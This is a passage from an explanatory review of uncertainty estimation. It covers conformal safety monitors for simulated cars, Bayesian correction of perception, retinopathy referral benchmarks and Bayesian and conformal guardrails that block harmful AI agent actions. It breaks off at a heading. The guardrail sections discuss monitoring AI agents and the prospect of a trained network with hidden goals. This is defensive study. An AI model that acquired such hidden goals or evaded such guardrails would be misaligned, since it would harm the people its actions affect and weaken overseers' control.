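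Gui and colleagues showed that this penalty disappears, up to a constant factor, if the permitted gap between the observed and target rates shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the error count is about to leave the permitted range.

Adaptive methods also need feedback on whether each prediction was right. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) points out that a running controller may not have this feedback. This is a particular problem for a monitor that triggers the brakes, because nobody finds out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

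To guard against a bad start, the method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) combines the adaptive rule with calibration on whole runs and keeps the margin largest at the beginning, when data are scarce. Its guarantee limits only the share of time steps with errors above the margin, so such an error can still occur when it is most dangerous.

### A monitor for out-of-distribution driving

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tests adaptive conformal prediction on two simulated cars in conditions unlike those in training. One is a small race car that uses a laser scanner to steer through hallways. The other drives on a track with up to five other vehicles, after training with only one.

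The monitor predicts the car's next five positions and calculates the clearance that will remain beyond the required safe distance. It raises an alarm if this clearance is smaller than an error margin, which the adaptive rule adjusts. The monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly and later uses them to train additional predictors. During a drive, it selects the predictor whose training data most resemble the current situation.

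The table gives the percentage of safety violations that each version caught, followed by the percentage of its alarms that were correct.

| Method | Five laser rays missing | Noisy laser | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 48 / 100 | 79 / 97 | 82 / 71 |
| Standard conformal | 56 / 85 | 90 / 79 | 90 / 67 |
| Robust conformal | 45 / 87 | 63 / 87 | 77 / 71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 56 / 92 | 96 / 61 | 97 / 54 |
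| Adaptive, with retraining | 94 / 76 | 98 / 79 | 98 / 59 |

The adaptive rule helped with the noisy laser and the extra vehicles but also raised more false alarms. With five laser rays missing, it caught no more violations than standard conformal prediction did. Its coverage still stayed within the theoretical bounds, so a monitor can meet its long-run coverage guarantee and still miss 44% of the violations. Robust conformal prediction had no valid guarantee in these tests, because the shifts were larger than it allows.

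When rays were missing, the largest improvement came from retraining, which raised the share of violations caught from 56% to 94%. But retraining needed examples from the new conditions, and in this case Lin and colleagues gave runs that ended in a crash 80% of the weight in training. A simulator can produce crashes safely, but a real car would have to learn from its first few collisions or near misses.

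The monitor also received error-free data on the map, the car's state and the obstacles, so the missing rays and the noise affected only the controller. In real fog, the monitor's sensors would also be less accurate.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) test a conformal monitor in that harder setting in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor gets only a camera image from the CARLA driving simulator with the planned path drawn on it. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, predicts whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. The method then calibrates "safe" and "unsafe" separately and gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one.

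On scenarios absent from the calibration set, one model flagged 4.6% of unsafe paths before calibration and 89.6% afterwards, close to the 90% target. After calibration, it also raised false alarms on 51.8% of safe paths. Since only about one path in six was unsafe, about three out of four alarms were false.

Without the extra weight for similar scenes, the monitor caught 77.5% of unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 27.7% of safe ones. With the weighting, it caught about 301 more unsafe paths on the 15,321 test images but raised about 3,090 more false alarms. The weighting is worth using if missing an unsafe path is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Hitting a pedestrian is surely that much worse, but passengers wouldn't tolerate a car that braked for half of all safe paths. An alarm would have to trigger something milder, such as slowing down or a second check.

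### Correcting learned perception

A Bayesian network can also correct the measurements a controller receives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for adaptive cruise control in the CARLA simulator, where a car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Neural networks estimate the car's lane position and its distance to that vehicle from camera images, and their estimates get worse in rain and fog.

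The correction works in four steps:

1. Drive in 20 kinds of weather and record about 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states.
2. Train a Bayesian neural network to predict the true state from the estimate.
3. While driving, draw many possible true states for each new estimate.
4. Pass the riskiest of these states to the controller.

For example, if the camera system estimates a gap of 25 metres and the draws range from 18 to 30 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 18 metres. The number of draws is therefore also a safety setting, because taking more draws usually produces a more extreme state.

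Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all of them with perfect measurements, but with learned perception it was unsafe in 45, every combination with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect measurements.

The results depended heavily on the controller. The same correction made one controller safe in all 15 of its failed combinations, another in 12, and the third in only 6. A team that tested only the first would have concluded that the method always works.

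The method's safety proof assumes that the draws always cover the true state. In tests, the draws covered it 91.2% of the time, and Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to cases where the draws missed it. They concede that any method that learns from data would face the same problem, including quantile regression, a standard way of learning upper and lower limits. They didn't test quantile regression, so the 33 recovered cases are evidence for acting on the riskiest plausible state more than for Bayesian inference.

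A conformal layer could widen the range of states until it covered the true state in, say, 99% of calibration drives. The car would then brake more often, and coverage could still fall below 99% in kinds of weather those drives didn't include.

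## Eye-scan screening, where uncertain cases go to a doctor

In eye screening, a verdict may take several seconds, so the extra running time of Bayesian inference hardly matters. A car, by contrast, has to act on each verdict within a fraction of a second. A rejected scan goes to a doctor, whereas a rejection in a car means slowing down or stopping. The choice of method for eye screening therefore depends on how many errors each method lets through and how much of the doctors' time it uses.

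Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that missing a sight-threatening case has irreversible consequences, while a false alarm leads only to a follow-up examination. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) compared Bayesian and ordinary neural networks at detecting the disease.

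### How to read a referral curve

A referral curve plots a network's accuracy on the scans it keeps against the share of scans it refers to a doctor. To draw one, Band and colleagues sort the test scans by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain share, compute accuracy on the rest, and repeat this for every possible share.

For example, their dropout network classified 90.9% of familiar scans correctly with no referral. When half the scans went to a doctor, it was right on 97.4% of the rest. Out of 1,000 scans, the network would make 91 errors without referral and 13 on the 500 scans it kept. The other 78 errors were in the referred half, so the detection rate was 86% at a rejection rate of 50%. Random referral would have left the accuracy at 90.9%, and a perfect ranking would have reached 100% after referring 9.1% of the scans.

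A clinic can use a curve of accuracy against referral rate to find the smallest share of scans it must refer to reach 95% accuracy, or the accuracy it will get if its doctors can look at only 20% of scans. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, explains that the area under such a curve summarises how well a method ranks scans by uncertainty, without fixing a threshold. But a clinic works at one referral rate, and the method with the better area may be worse at that rate.

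Band and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction. With two classes, this entropy depends only on the average probability of disease and is highest at 50%. The ranking doesn't separately use the variance between a Bayesian network's draws, so the network can score better in this benchmark only through better average probabilities.

### The scans and the methods

The training data came from EyePACS, a collection of scans from the United States that experts had graded from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most severe form). Grades 2 to 4 counted as disease, which made up about 19% of the 42,670 test scans. Some of the labels are wrong. The benchmark has two kinds of distribution shift:

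- **Country:** the networks learned from 35,126 EyePACS scans and then judged 2,929 scans from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients, different cameras and noisier images.
- **Severity:** the networks learned only from grades 0 to 2 and then judged 3,524 scans of grades 3 and 4. All of these show disease, so every error is a missed case.

Band and colleagues compared a single ordinary network, the baseline, with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of three networks, and four other kinds of VI. They also tested ensembles of three Bayesian networks. All the methods used the same 50-layer architecture, and each Bayesian network averaged five draws per scan. Mean-field VI, the common form, gives each weight an independent normal distribution. Radial VI is a variant that draws the weights differently to make training less noisy. Function-space VI compares the network's outputs, rather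 than its weights, with a prior. Rank-1 VI keeps most weights fixed and learns distributions only for vectors that rescale them.

### Results with and without shift

The table gives accuracy in percent with no referral, followed by accuracy on the kept scans when half are referred.

| Method | Familiar US scans | Indian scans | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 / 95.9 | 86.2 / 87.6 | 74.4 / 93.2 |
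| Dropout | 90.9 / 97.4 | 86.8 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 99.5 |
| Mean-field VI | 85.7 / 94.5 | 84.1 / 92.1 | 71.5 / 86.7 |
| Radial VI | 74.2 / 81.8 | 71.8 / 81.5 | 52.0 / 59.3 |
| Function-space VI | 89.8 / 96.4 | 87.6 / 90.7 | 68.6 / 88.5 |
| Rank-1 VI | 87.7 / 95.3 | 86.2 / 91.4 | 67.5 / 82.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 / 97.2 | 87.5 / 92.4 | 74.5 / 89.8 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6 / 97.8 | 87.6 / 88.0 | 87.4 / 99.4 |
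| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8 / 95.4 | 87.0 / 93.7 | 73.5 / 87.4 |

Band and colleagues trained each method six times. If the margins in their tables are standard errors, as in their plots, the gains over the ordinary network at 50% referral are as follows, in percentage points:

| Method | Familiar US scans | Indian scans | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | +1.5 ± 0.4 | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +6.3 ± 3.3 |
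| Mean-field VI | −1.4 ± 0.4 | +4.5 ± 1.6 | −6.5 ± 5.2 |
| Function-space VI | +0.5 ± 0.4 | +3.1 ± 1.7 | −4.7 ± 3.5 |
| Deep ensemble | +1.3 ± 0.4 | +4.8 ± 1.7 | −3.4 ± 3.5 |

With only six runs, a gain should be about two and a half times its standard error to make chance an unlikely explanation. Dropout meets that threshold on familiar scans, mean-field VI meets it on Indian scans, and the deep ensemble meets it on both. However, the deep ensemble's standard errors are probably too small because the ensembles shared members. On severe cases, dropout's clearest gain came when no cases were referred to a doctor. It was right 12 percentage points (± 3.0) more often than the ordinary network, missing about 136 of every 1,000 severe cases compared with the ordinary network's 256.

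About half of dropout's gain on familiar scans came from making fewer errors before referral. Out of 1,000 scans, the ordinary network made 114 errors, and referring half the scans to a doctor caught 82% of them, missing about 20. At the same rate, referral would have missed 16 of dropout's 91 errors, but it missed only 13. Dropout also reduces overfitting during training, so some of the gain may not come from averaging several draws. To measure how much, the benchmark would need a network trained with dropout but run once with it switched off, which it doesn't include.

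The ranking of methods changed completely between the US and Indian scans. Mean-field VI did worse than an ordinary network on the US scans but clearly better on the Indian ones, where dropout lost its advantage. A team that chose its method using US data would have picked dropout and gained almost nothing from it in India.

AUC, the usual summary of accuracy, would not have revealed the problem. It is the chance that a network gives a random diseased scan a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one. The ordinary network's AUC was 87.4% on the US scans and 92.2% on the Indian ones, so it seemed to work well on both. But it was wrong on 14.6% of the 30% of Indian scans where it was most certain, compared with 13.8% of all the Indian scans. Sending uncertain scans to a doctor had therefore slightly raised the network's error rate on the rest. The problem remained when Band and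 colleagues gave the Indian set the same mix of grades as the US set, which suggests that the cameras or the patients were responsible.

None of the methods identified the Indian scans as unfamiliar, either. A random Indian scan had higher uncertainty than a random US scan only about 38% of the time with the ordinary network or dropout, and 52% of the time with the best method, the mean-field ensemble. A clinic would do better to identify unfamiliar scans by recording which camera took each one.

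Tuning with a few hundred local scans helped some methods more than switching methods would have. Band and colleagues repeated the tuning of each method's settings with 733 labelled Indian scans in the validation data, without training on them. Averaged over all referral rates, radial VI's accuracy on the Indian test scans rose from 81.9% to 92.7%, which moved it from among the worst single networks to among the best. Dropout rose from 88.9% to 90.8%, and the deep ensemble stayed near 91%.

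### Whether the older ranking holds

A newer study supports part of the ranking. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* reports 97.68% accuracy for dropout and 94.23% for mean-field VI on pooled data from APTOS and DDR, another public collection. Because the data are pooled, this comparison doesn't test the effect of a change of country.

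The largest new comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026; not the earlier paper on image networks with the same short title), found much smaller differences. It tested 242,000 retinal photographs for three diseases. For retinopathy, one of its networks had an AUC of 0.792 on its own, 0.791 with dropout and 0.794 as an ensemble. The methods that need more computation did not consistently beat the network's own top probability.

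The set-up partly explains this. All the methods used the same frozen, pre-trained network and differed only in a small linear layer on top. Such a layer has essentially one best solution, so five copies trained with different starting weights and data splits end up nearly alike. The result is evidence against applying Bayesian inference to only the last layer to save compute, but it doesn't show that ensembles of whole networks no longer help.

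Averaging predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph had larger effects, some good and some bad. For glaucoma, it lowered the error rate averaged over all referral rates to 0.042, from 0.078 with the top probability. For age-related macular degeneration, it lowered another network's AUC from 0.883 to 0.810. Conformal prediction came close to its target coverage across these settings. This helps a clinic set a threshold but not rank uncertain scans.

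Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, also changed only the last layer. On 1,878 DDR scans, mean-field VI reduced missed cases from 188 to 129 but raised false alarms from 199 to 307. Its AUC was slightly lower than the ordinary layer's (0.863 vs. 0.869), so lowering the ordinary layer's threshold might have had much the same effect.

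In the same paper, detection fell sharply when the data shifted. A layer designed to become less certain far from its training data caught 98% of diseased scans on APTOS, the dataset it was trained on, but 27% on DDR. It missed 616 diseased scans on DDR, and referring the most uncertain 20% of scans to a doctor still left 519 missed.

Outside eye screening, *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five methods on skin lesions. The methods largely agreed on which cases were hard, and deep ensembles gave the best-calibrated probabilities, but the study tested only familiar data. A review of 78 fetal ultrasound studies, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), suggests why that limitation matters. Only 19 of the studies measured calibration, and the median gap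 between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 on familiar data and 0.17 on shifted data.

Dropout's lead in the 2022 benchmark therefore isn't a general rule. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, found similar instability on small non-medical datasets. With 50 training examples from one of them, dropout almost certainly beat deep ensembles, but with 200 it almost certainly lost. Deep ensembles are still a good method to try early, but a clinic has to compare them with an ordinary network on its own scans.

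### What the errors and readings cost

The benchmark gives no prices, so these are invented. A missed disease costs $1,000, a false alarm $100, and a doctor's reading of a referred scan $40. Each extra run of a network costs 1 cent, and tuning a Bayesian method costs $10,000 once. Band and colleagues don't split the errors on kept scans into missed cases and false alarms. If the two are equally common, the average error costs $550.

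The next table applies these prices to 10,000 scans with half referred, leaving out computing and tuning. It assumes that doctors are always right.

| Method | Errors, US scans | Total cost | Errors, Indian scans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 205 | $312,750 | 620 | $541,000 |
| Dropout | 130 | $271,500 | 595 | $527,250 |
| Deep ensemble | 140 | $277,000 | 380 | $409,000 |
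| Mean-field ensemble | 230 | $326,500 | 315 | $373,250 |
| Doctors read everything | 0 | $400,000 | 0 | $400,000 |

On the US scans, dropout saves $41,250 over the first 10,000 scans compared with the ordinary network. The four extra runs per scan cost $400 in total, and after tuning the clinic is still about $31,000 ahead. Given the spread between training runs, the saving could be from about $19,000 to $64,000, and even the low end is more than the cost of computing and tuning. A deep ensemble also gives most of the saving.

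In India, having doctors read every scan would be cheaper than using the ordinary network, dropout or the deep ensemble. The mean-field ensemble is cheaper still, but on scans from the home population it costs $55,000 more than dropout. It would be a better choice than dropout only if more than about a quarter of the scans came from a population like the Indian one. A clinic would have to know that its new patients resembled those in APTOS before choosing it on that basis.

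The prices also show that entropy is a poor rule for choosing which scans to refer. If the probability of disease is p, a verdict of "healthy" has an expected cost of $1,000 × p, and a verdict of "disease" has an expected cost of $100 × (1 − p). A doctor's reading is cheaper than both when p is between 4% and 60%. The clinic should refer a scan with a 5% probability of disease and send a patient with a 65% probability straight to follow-up. Ranking by entropy would put the second scan first, because its diagnosis is far more uncertain. Changing the rule costs nothing, but the new rule works only if the probabilities are about right.

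### When doctors are scarce

Suppose the doctors can read only 20% of the scans. Linear interpolation between the benchmark's figures for referring no scans and referring half of them gives about 766 errors per 10,000 US scans for the ordinary network and 598 for dropout. Both numbers are probably too high, since the first referrals usually catch the most errors. Dropout's advantage grows from 75 errors to about 168, and its worth rises from $41,250 to $92,400.

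If doctors read none of the scans, dropout would make 230 fewer errors, saving $126,500. All of that saving would come from dropout's higher accuracy, because the clinic would have no use for the uncertainty estimate. If doctors read every scan, the choice of network wouldn't matter. A better ranking of uncertain scans is therefore valuable only when doctors read some of the scans but not all.

On the Indian scans, the mean-field ensemble loses its lead over the ordinary deep ensemble when doctors are scarce. By the same straight-line estimate, each leaves about 900 errors when 20% of scans are referred. The mean-field ensemble is better at 50% referral because its accuracy rises faster as more scans go to a doctor, but a clinic short of doctors can't refer that many. An ensemble of rank-1 networks would leave about 830 errors at 20% referral, so a Bayesian method could still help, but that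 ensemble is worth only about $38,000 more than the deep ensemble.

The referral rate also understates the doctors' workload, because patients whose scans the network marks as diseased need an appointment too. In Mardhani's test, the Bayesian layer referred 375 of the 1,878 DDR scans as uncertain and marked another 818 as diseased, so 64% of the scans would have led to work for a doctor. It still missed 72 cases. (Nearly half of the DDR scans show disease, so the share would be lower in ordinary screening.)

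Lowering the threshold for "disease" doesn't solve the shortage. At a threshold of 3%, the ordinary layer caught every diseased DDR scan but raised false alarms on 928 of the 1,034 healthy ones. In *Beyond the Model*, Jena and Rayguru (2026) used three fairly weak networks to test different targets for the share of diseased scans caught. At a target of about 95%, the best single network raised 3,220 false alarms on 3,904 healthy scans, and the two ensembles that averaged or combined probabilities raised slightly more. Lowering the target to 90% cut false alarms by about 17%, and a weighted ensemble at 90% raised nearly 25% fewer than a single network at 95%. A clinic that uses the lower target saves doctors' time but misses up to twice as many cases.

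## A Bayesian guardrail for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts on its own, for example by deleting files, sending messages or making payments. A guardrail is a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it may have to predict a kind of harm that has never happened. A clinic can test its network on thousands of scans that doctors have already graded, but developers of agents have no such collection for the harms that worry them most.

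Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that keeps a posterior over theories of how the world works. It blocks an action if any still-plausible theory assigns it too high a probability of harm. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote can go wrong if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below that member's.

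### Why an average can hide a danger

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old files, and the guardrail allows any action with less than a 5% chance of harm. Three theories fit what the guardrail has observed so far:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| A few people sometimes read them | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
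| The billing system needs them every month | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The last column adds up to 4.8%, so a guardrail that averages over the theories allows the deletion. If the billing theory is true, the deletion will almost certainly do harm.

Averaging still minimises expected loss if the posterior is right. A designer who thinks harm is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block should set the limit near 0.1%, and then the averaged guardrail would block the deletion too. But Bengio and colleagues want to limit the probability of harm under the true theory. Otherwise an agent could keep repeating a harmful action because it is safe under most theories.

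### The bound for independent data

The simpler of their two bounds assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest value of posterior × chance of harm, which is the billing theory in the example, and uses that theory's estimate of 90%. After enough observations,

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ chance of harm under the chosen theory.

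The bound also requires that the theories are all different, that one could number them in a list, and that the true one has a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so at some point it becomes the largest. From then on,

posterior of truth × harm under chosen theory
≥ posterior of chosen theory × harm under chosen theory
≥ posterior of truth × harm under truth.

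Dividing by the posterior of the truth gives the bound.

The weakness is that nobody knows how many observations are enough. Suppose the true theory still has a posterior of 5% and gives an action a 90% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 90% and gives the action a 6% chance of harm. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 4.5% for the true theory and 5.4% for the false one, so the guardrail picks the false theory and reports a risk of 6%.

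### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations aren't independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory only if

its posterior ≥ α × the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining theories gives. If the designer accepts a failure probability of δ, and

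α < δ × prior probability of the true theory,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The guarantee covers every step and every action that the agent considers.

In the file example, if the three theories started with equal priors and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. The billing theory has a posterior of 5%, so it stays, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. (They also prove a weaker bound, which divides the largest posterior × chance by δ × prior. In this example it limits the chance of harm to 270%, which is no limit at all.)

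The proof rests on the fact that evidence seldom counts strongly against a true theory. Such evidence lowers the true theory's posterior and so raises 1/posterior. Suppose the posterior is 25%, so 1/posterior is 4, and a single rival has the other 75%. The true theory gives the next reading a 50% chance of being an alarm, and the rival gives it 90%. An alarm lowers the true theory's posterior to about 16% and raises 1/posterior to 6.4. A quiet reading raises the posterior to 62.5% and lowers 1/posterior to 1.6. Both outcomes are equally likely under the true theory, so 1/posterior averages 4 after the reading, the same as before it.

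This number can't rise on average, whatever the rival theories are. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits its chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value to 5%. The truth's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to a share price. A share whose price can't rise on average can't have a better than 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, because buying it and waiting would then be profitable on average.

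Both bounds fail if the true theory isn't on the list. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the prior gives probability to only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. If those theories put the favoured side at 70%, ten more heads than tails makes the odds about 4,800 to 1 for the heads theory, and a later surplus of tails reverses them. The posterior swings between the two false theories forever and often puts almost all the probability on one of them.

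### The cost of counting improbable theories

The guardrail becomes more cautious as the number of theories grows. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% failure probability, α must be below

0.05 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00005.

A theory can therefore block an action even when the guardrail assigns that theory a probability of only 0.01%. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be 1,000 times smaller.

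Bengio and colleagues tested this with a simulated game. An agent chooses one of 10 actions at each step, for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent knows, and a hidden list specifies which features earn reward. An action's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a theory.

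If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. The limit is close to the best action's average reward in a typical game, so the actions with the highest average rewards tend to be the most dangerous. At every step, the guardrail blocks actions whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold C. If it blocks all ten actions, the game ends.

They ran 10,000 games with each of four guardrails:

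| Guardrail | Estimate that it compares with C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | Average over all theories | No deaths at a small C, frequent deaths at a larger one |
| Independent-data bound | Estimate of the theory with the highest posterior × chance | Very cautious, although the data break its assumptions |
| Dependent-data bound | Highest estimate among the theories that α keeps | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0, frequent deaths with α near 1 |
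| True theory | True chance of an explosion | Almost no deaths at a small C, many at C = 0.1 |

Even an agent with perfect knowledge is unsafe if the threshold is too high. If it took a 10% risk of dying at each of 25 steps, it would die in 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%, of games.

The low reward with a small α makes sense because evidence accumulates slowly. If two theories differ by 1 in the average reward of some action, each try of that action shifts the log-odds between them by 0.5 on average. A theory that starts out as probable as the true one has to lose about 9.9 in log-odds to fall below 0.00005, which takes about 20 tries, or most of a game.

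At moderate values of α, the dependent-data guardrail did about as well as the averaged one, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But its estimate is guaranteed to be high enough only with probability 1 − 1,024 × α, which falls to zero once α reaches about 0.001. A designer who raises α above that to get more work out of the agent loses the guarantee. With a large α, the estimates were still too high more often than the bound guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

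The game also suits the averaged guardrail unusually well. The simulator draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail uses as its prior, so the averaged probabilities are right in the long run. The cautious bound should be most useful when the prior is poor but doesn't exclude the truth. The experiment doesn't test that case or include a frequentist guardrail.

### Approximation at realistic scale

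A computer can update every posterior exactly with 1,024 theories, but not with theories of how a company's software or its customers behave. Those posteriors have to be approximated, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems.

Approximation damages the cautious bound more than the average, because the bound depends on the least probable theories that still count, and these contribute little to the average. If the guardrail samples theories from its posterior, a theory with a posterior probability of 0.005% has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws, and it would take about 60,000 draws to raise that chance to 95%. Variational inference could miss such a theory entirely, because it tends to concentrate on one explanation.

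If an approximation is known never to understate the true theory's posterior by more than a factor of ten, dividing α by ten restores the guarantee. But finding that factor would require knowing the exact posterior, and a smaller α makes the guardrail block even more actions. The estimated chances of harm also need a margin. If they can be 2 percentage points too low, a limit of 5% has to drop to 3%.

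Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to find cautious theories quickly. They also hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, since a complete theory of an agent's surroundings would be too large to use.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing this idea into a system called Scientist AI. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early description of the system, keeps the cautious rule. The guardrail raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals.

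The more detailed design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A neural network learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about the harm that its own answers would cause. The guardrail calculates

increase in risk = log-odds of harm if it releases the answer − log-odds of harm if it withholds it,

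and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the system withholds its answer because releasing it would have a 30% chance of causing harm.

This rule uses one averaged probability of harm instead of the probability under the worst plausible theory. It would still block the file deletion if the risk without the deletion were 0.1%, because a rise to 4.8% multiplies the odds by about 50. But changes in log-odds don't closely track changes in expected harm. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and a rise from 10% to 18% both add about 0.7 to the log-odds, although the second adds about 800 times as much expected harm.

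Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds, together they could raise a risk from 0.01% to about 1.5%. The paper therefore treats the safety of a whole series of answers as a separate assumption.

Its main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network with hidden goals. The probability of a dangerous network is at most the largest share of such networks, before training, at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can currently calculate either number. To illustrate how small the share could be, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that does serious harm only if the guardrail makes 10,000 particular errors. If 1% of comparable networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

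The theorem doesn't rely on independence, and a guardrail's designer shouldn't either, because one gap in the training data can cause thousands of similar errors. The theorem doesn't cover unintended errors caused by too little data or computation. These errors matter most for the choice between frequentist and Bayesian uncertainty, but the paper addresses them only with safety margins and claims about accuracy as data and computation grow without limit.

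The guardrail has not yet been tested empirically. LawZero's listed research includes experiments on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activations, but none on the guardrail. In an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, podcast host Rob Wiblin raised critics' doubts about whether the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and whether it would arrive in time to matter.

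### How far current language models are from a posterior

A company that wanted a Bayesian guardrail today might simply ask an existing language model for probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether such answers at least agree with one another. Seven models received short sets of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and estimated the probability of an event. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability of each hidden explanation, and the probability of the event under each one. If a source has a 60% chance of being careful, and its claim is true with probability 90% if it is careful and 40% if it isn't, the direct answer should be

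0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

The average gap between the two routes was 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. For the other five models, it was between 0.15 and 0.37. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent.

Coherent answers can still be wrong. The models' direct answers differed from the true probabilities by 0.34 to 0.73 log-odds on average, and an error of 0.73 about doubles or halves the odds. The test used only events with true probabilities between 10% and 90%. A guardrail for serious harms has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, which is probably harder.

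The gap is a useful reason to reject a prediction because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. Within each model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with a gap of at most 0.1. A check with two possible explanations takes five questions, which would cost little more than a cent with GPT-6.1 Sol, since it answered 1,590 questions for about $4.

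### Thresholds from conformal risk control

The frequentist alternative uses a classifier instead of theories of the world. The classifier gives each proposed action a risk score, and the guardrail allows actions with scores up to a threshold. Conformal risk control sets that threshold using labelled past actions. It extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss, such as the number of harmful actions the guardrail allows.

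*CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate phone apps. With n labelled actions, it chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ harm budget.

With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold can allow at most 9 of them that are harmful. If past and future actions are exchangeable, this keeps the expected rate of harmful actions that the agent carries out within 1%, however poor the classifier is, though a poor classifier makes the guardrail block more actions.

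This rate is a share of all proposed actions, including the blocked ones. If the guardrail allows only a fifth of proposed actions, up to 5% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful under a 1% budget. *CORA*'s summary, that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, is therefore too strong. The budget can also be too loose to have any effect. If only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a guardrail that allowed everything would meet it.

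*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead limits the risk among the outputs that a language model releases, which is closer to what users care about. It also requires the limit to hold with a chosen probability across different calibration sets. Its standard version adds a margin to the measured risk, using the same formula that the CARLA study used for simulated drives. With this margin, certifying a risk limit of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 error-free calibration outputs above the threshold. When each output is either right or wrong, the exact calculation used for detection rates needs only 299 such outputs.

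*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that this kind of guarantee leads to a stricter threshold than an average guarantee does and typically needs more calibration data. It still seems the better choice for a company that sets one threshold for all its customers, since an unlucky calibration set would affect all of them.

An overall error budget can also hide a concentration of harm, just as average coverage can hide failures in fog. Suppose an agent's payment requests contain 1,000 fields, of which 100 are recipients and the rest are messages. A budget of 1% allows 10 violations, and if all 10 are wrong recipients, the error rate for recipients is 10%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore gives each role, such as recipient or message, its own threshold and budget. When a role has too few examples to certify on its own, the method pools it with other high-risk roles, so its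 guarantee again holds only on average across the pool.

### Harms without past examples

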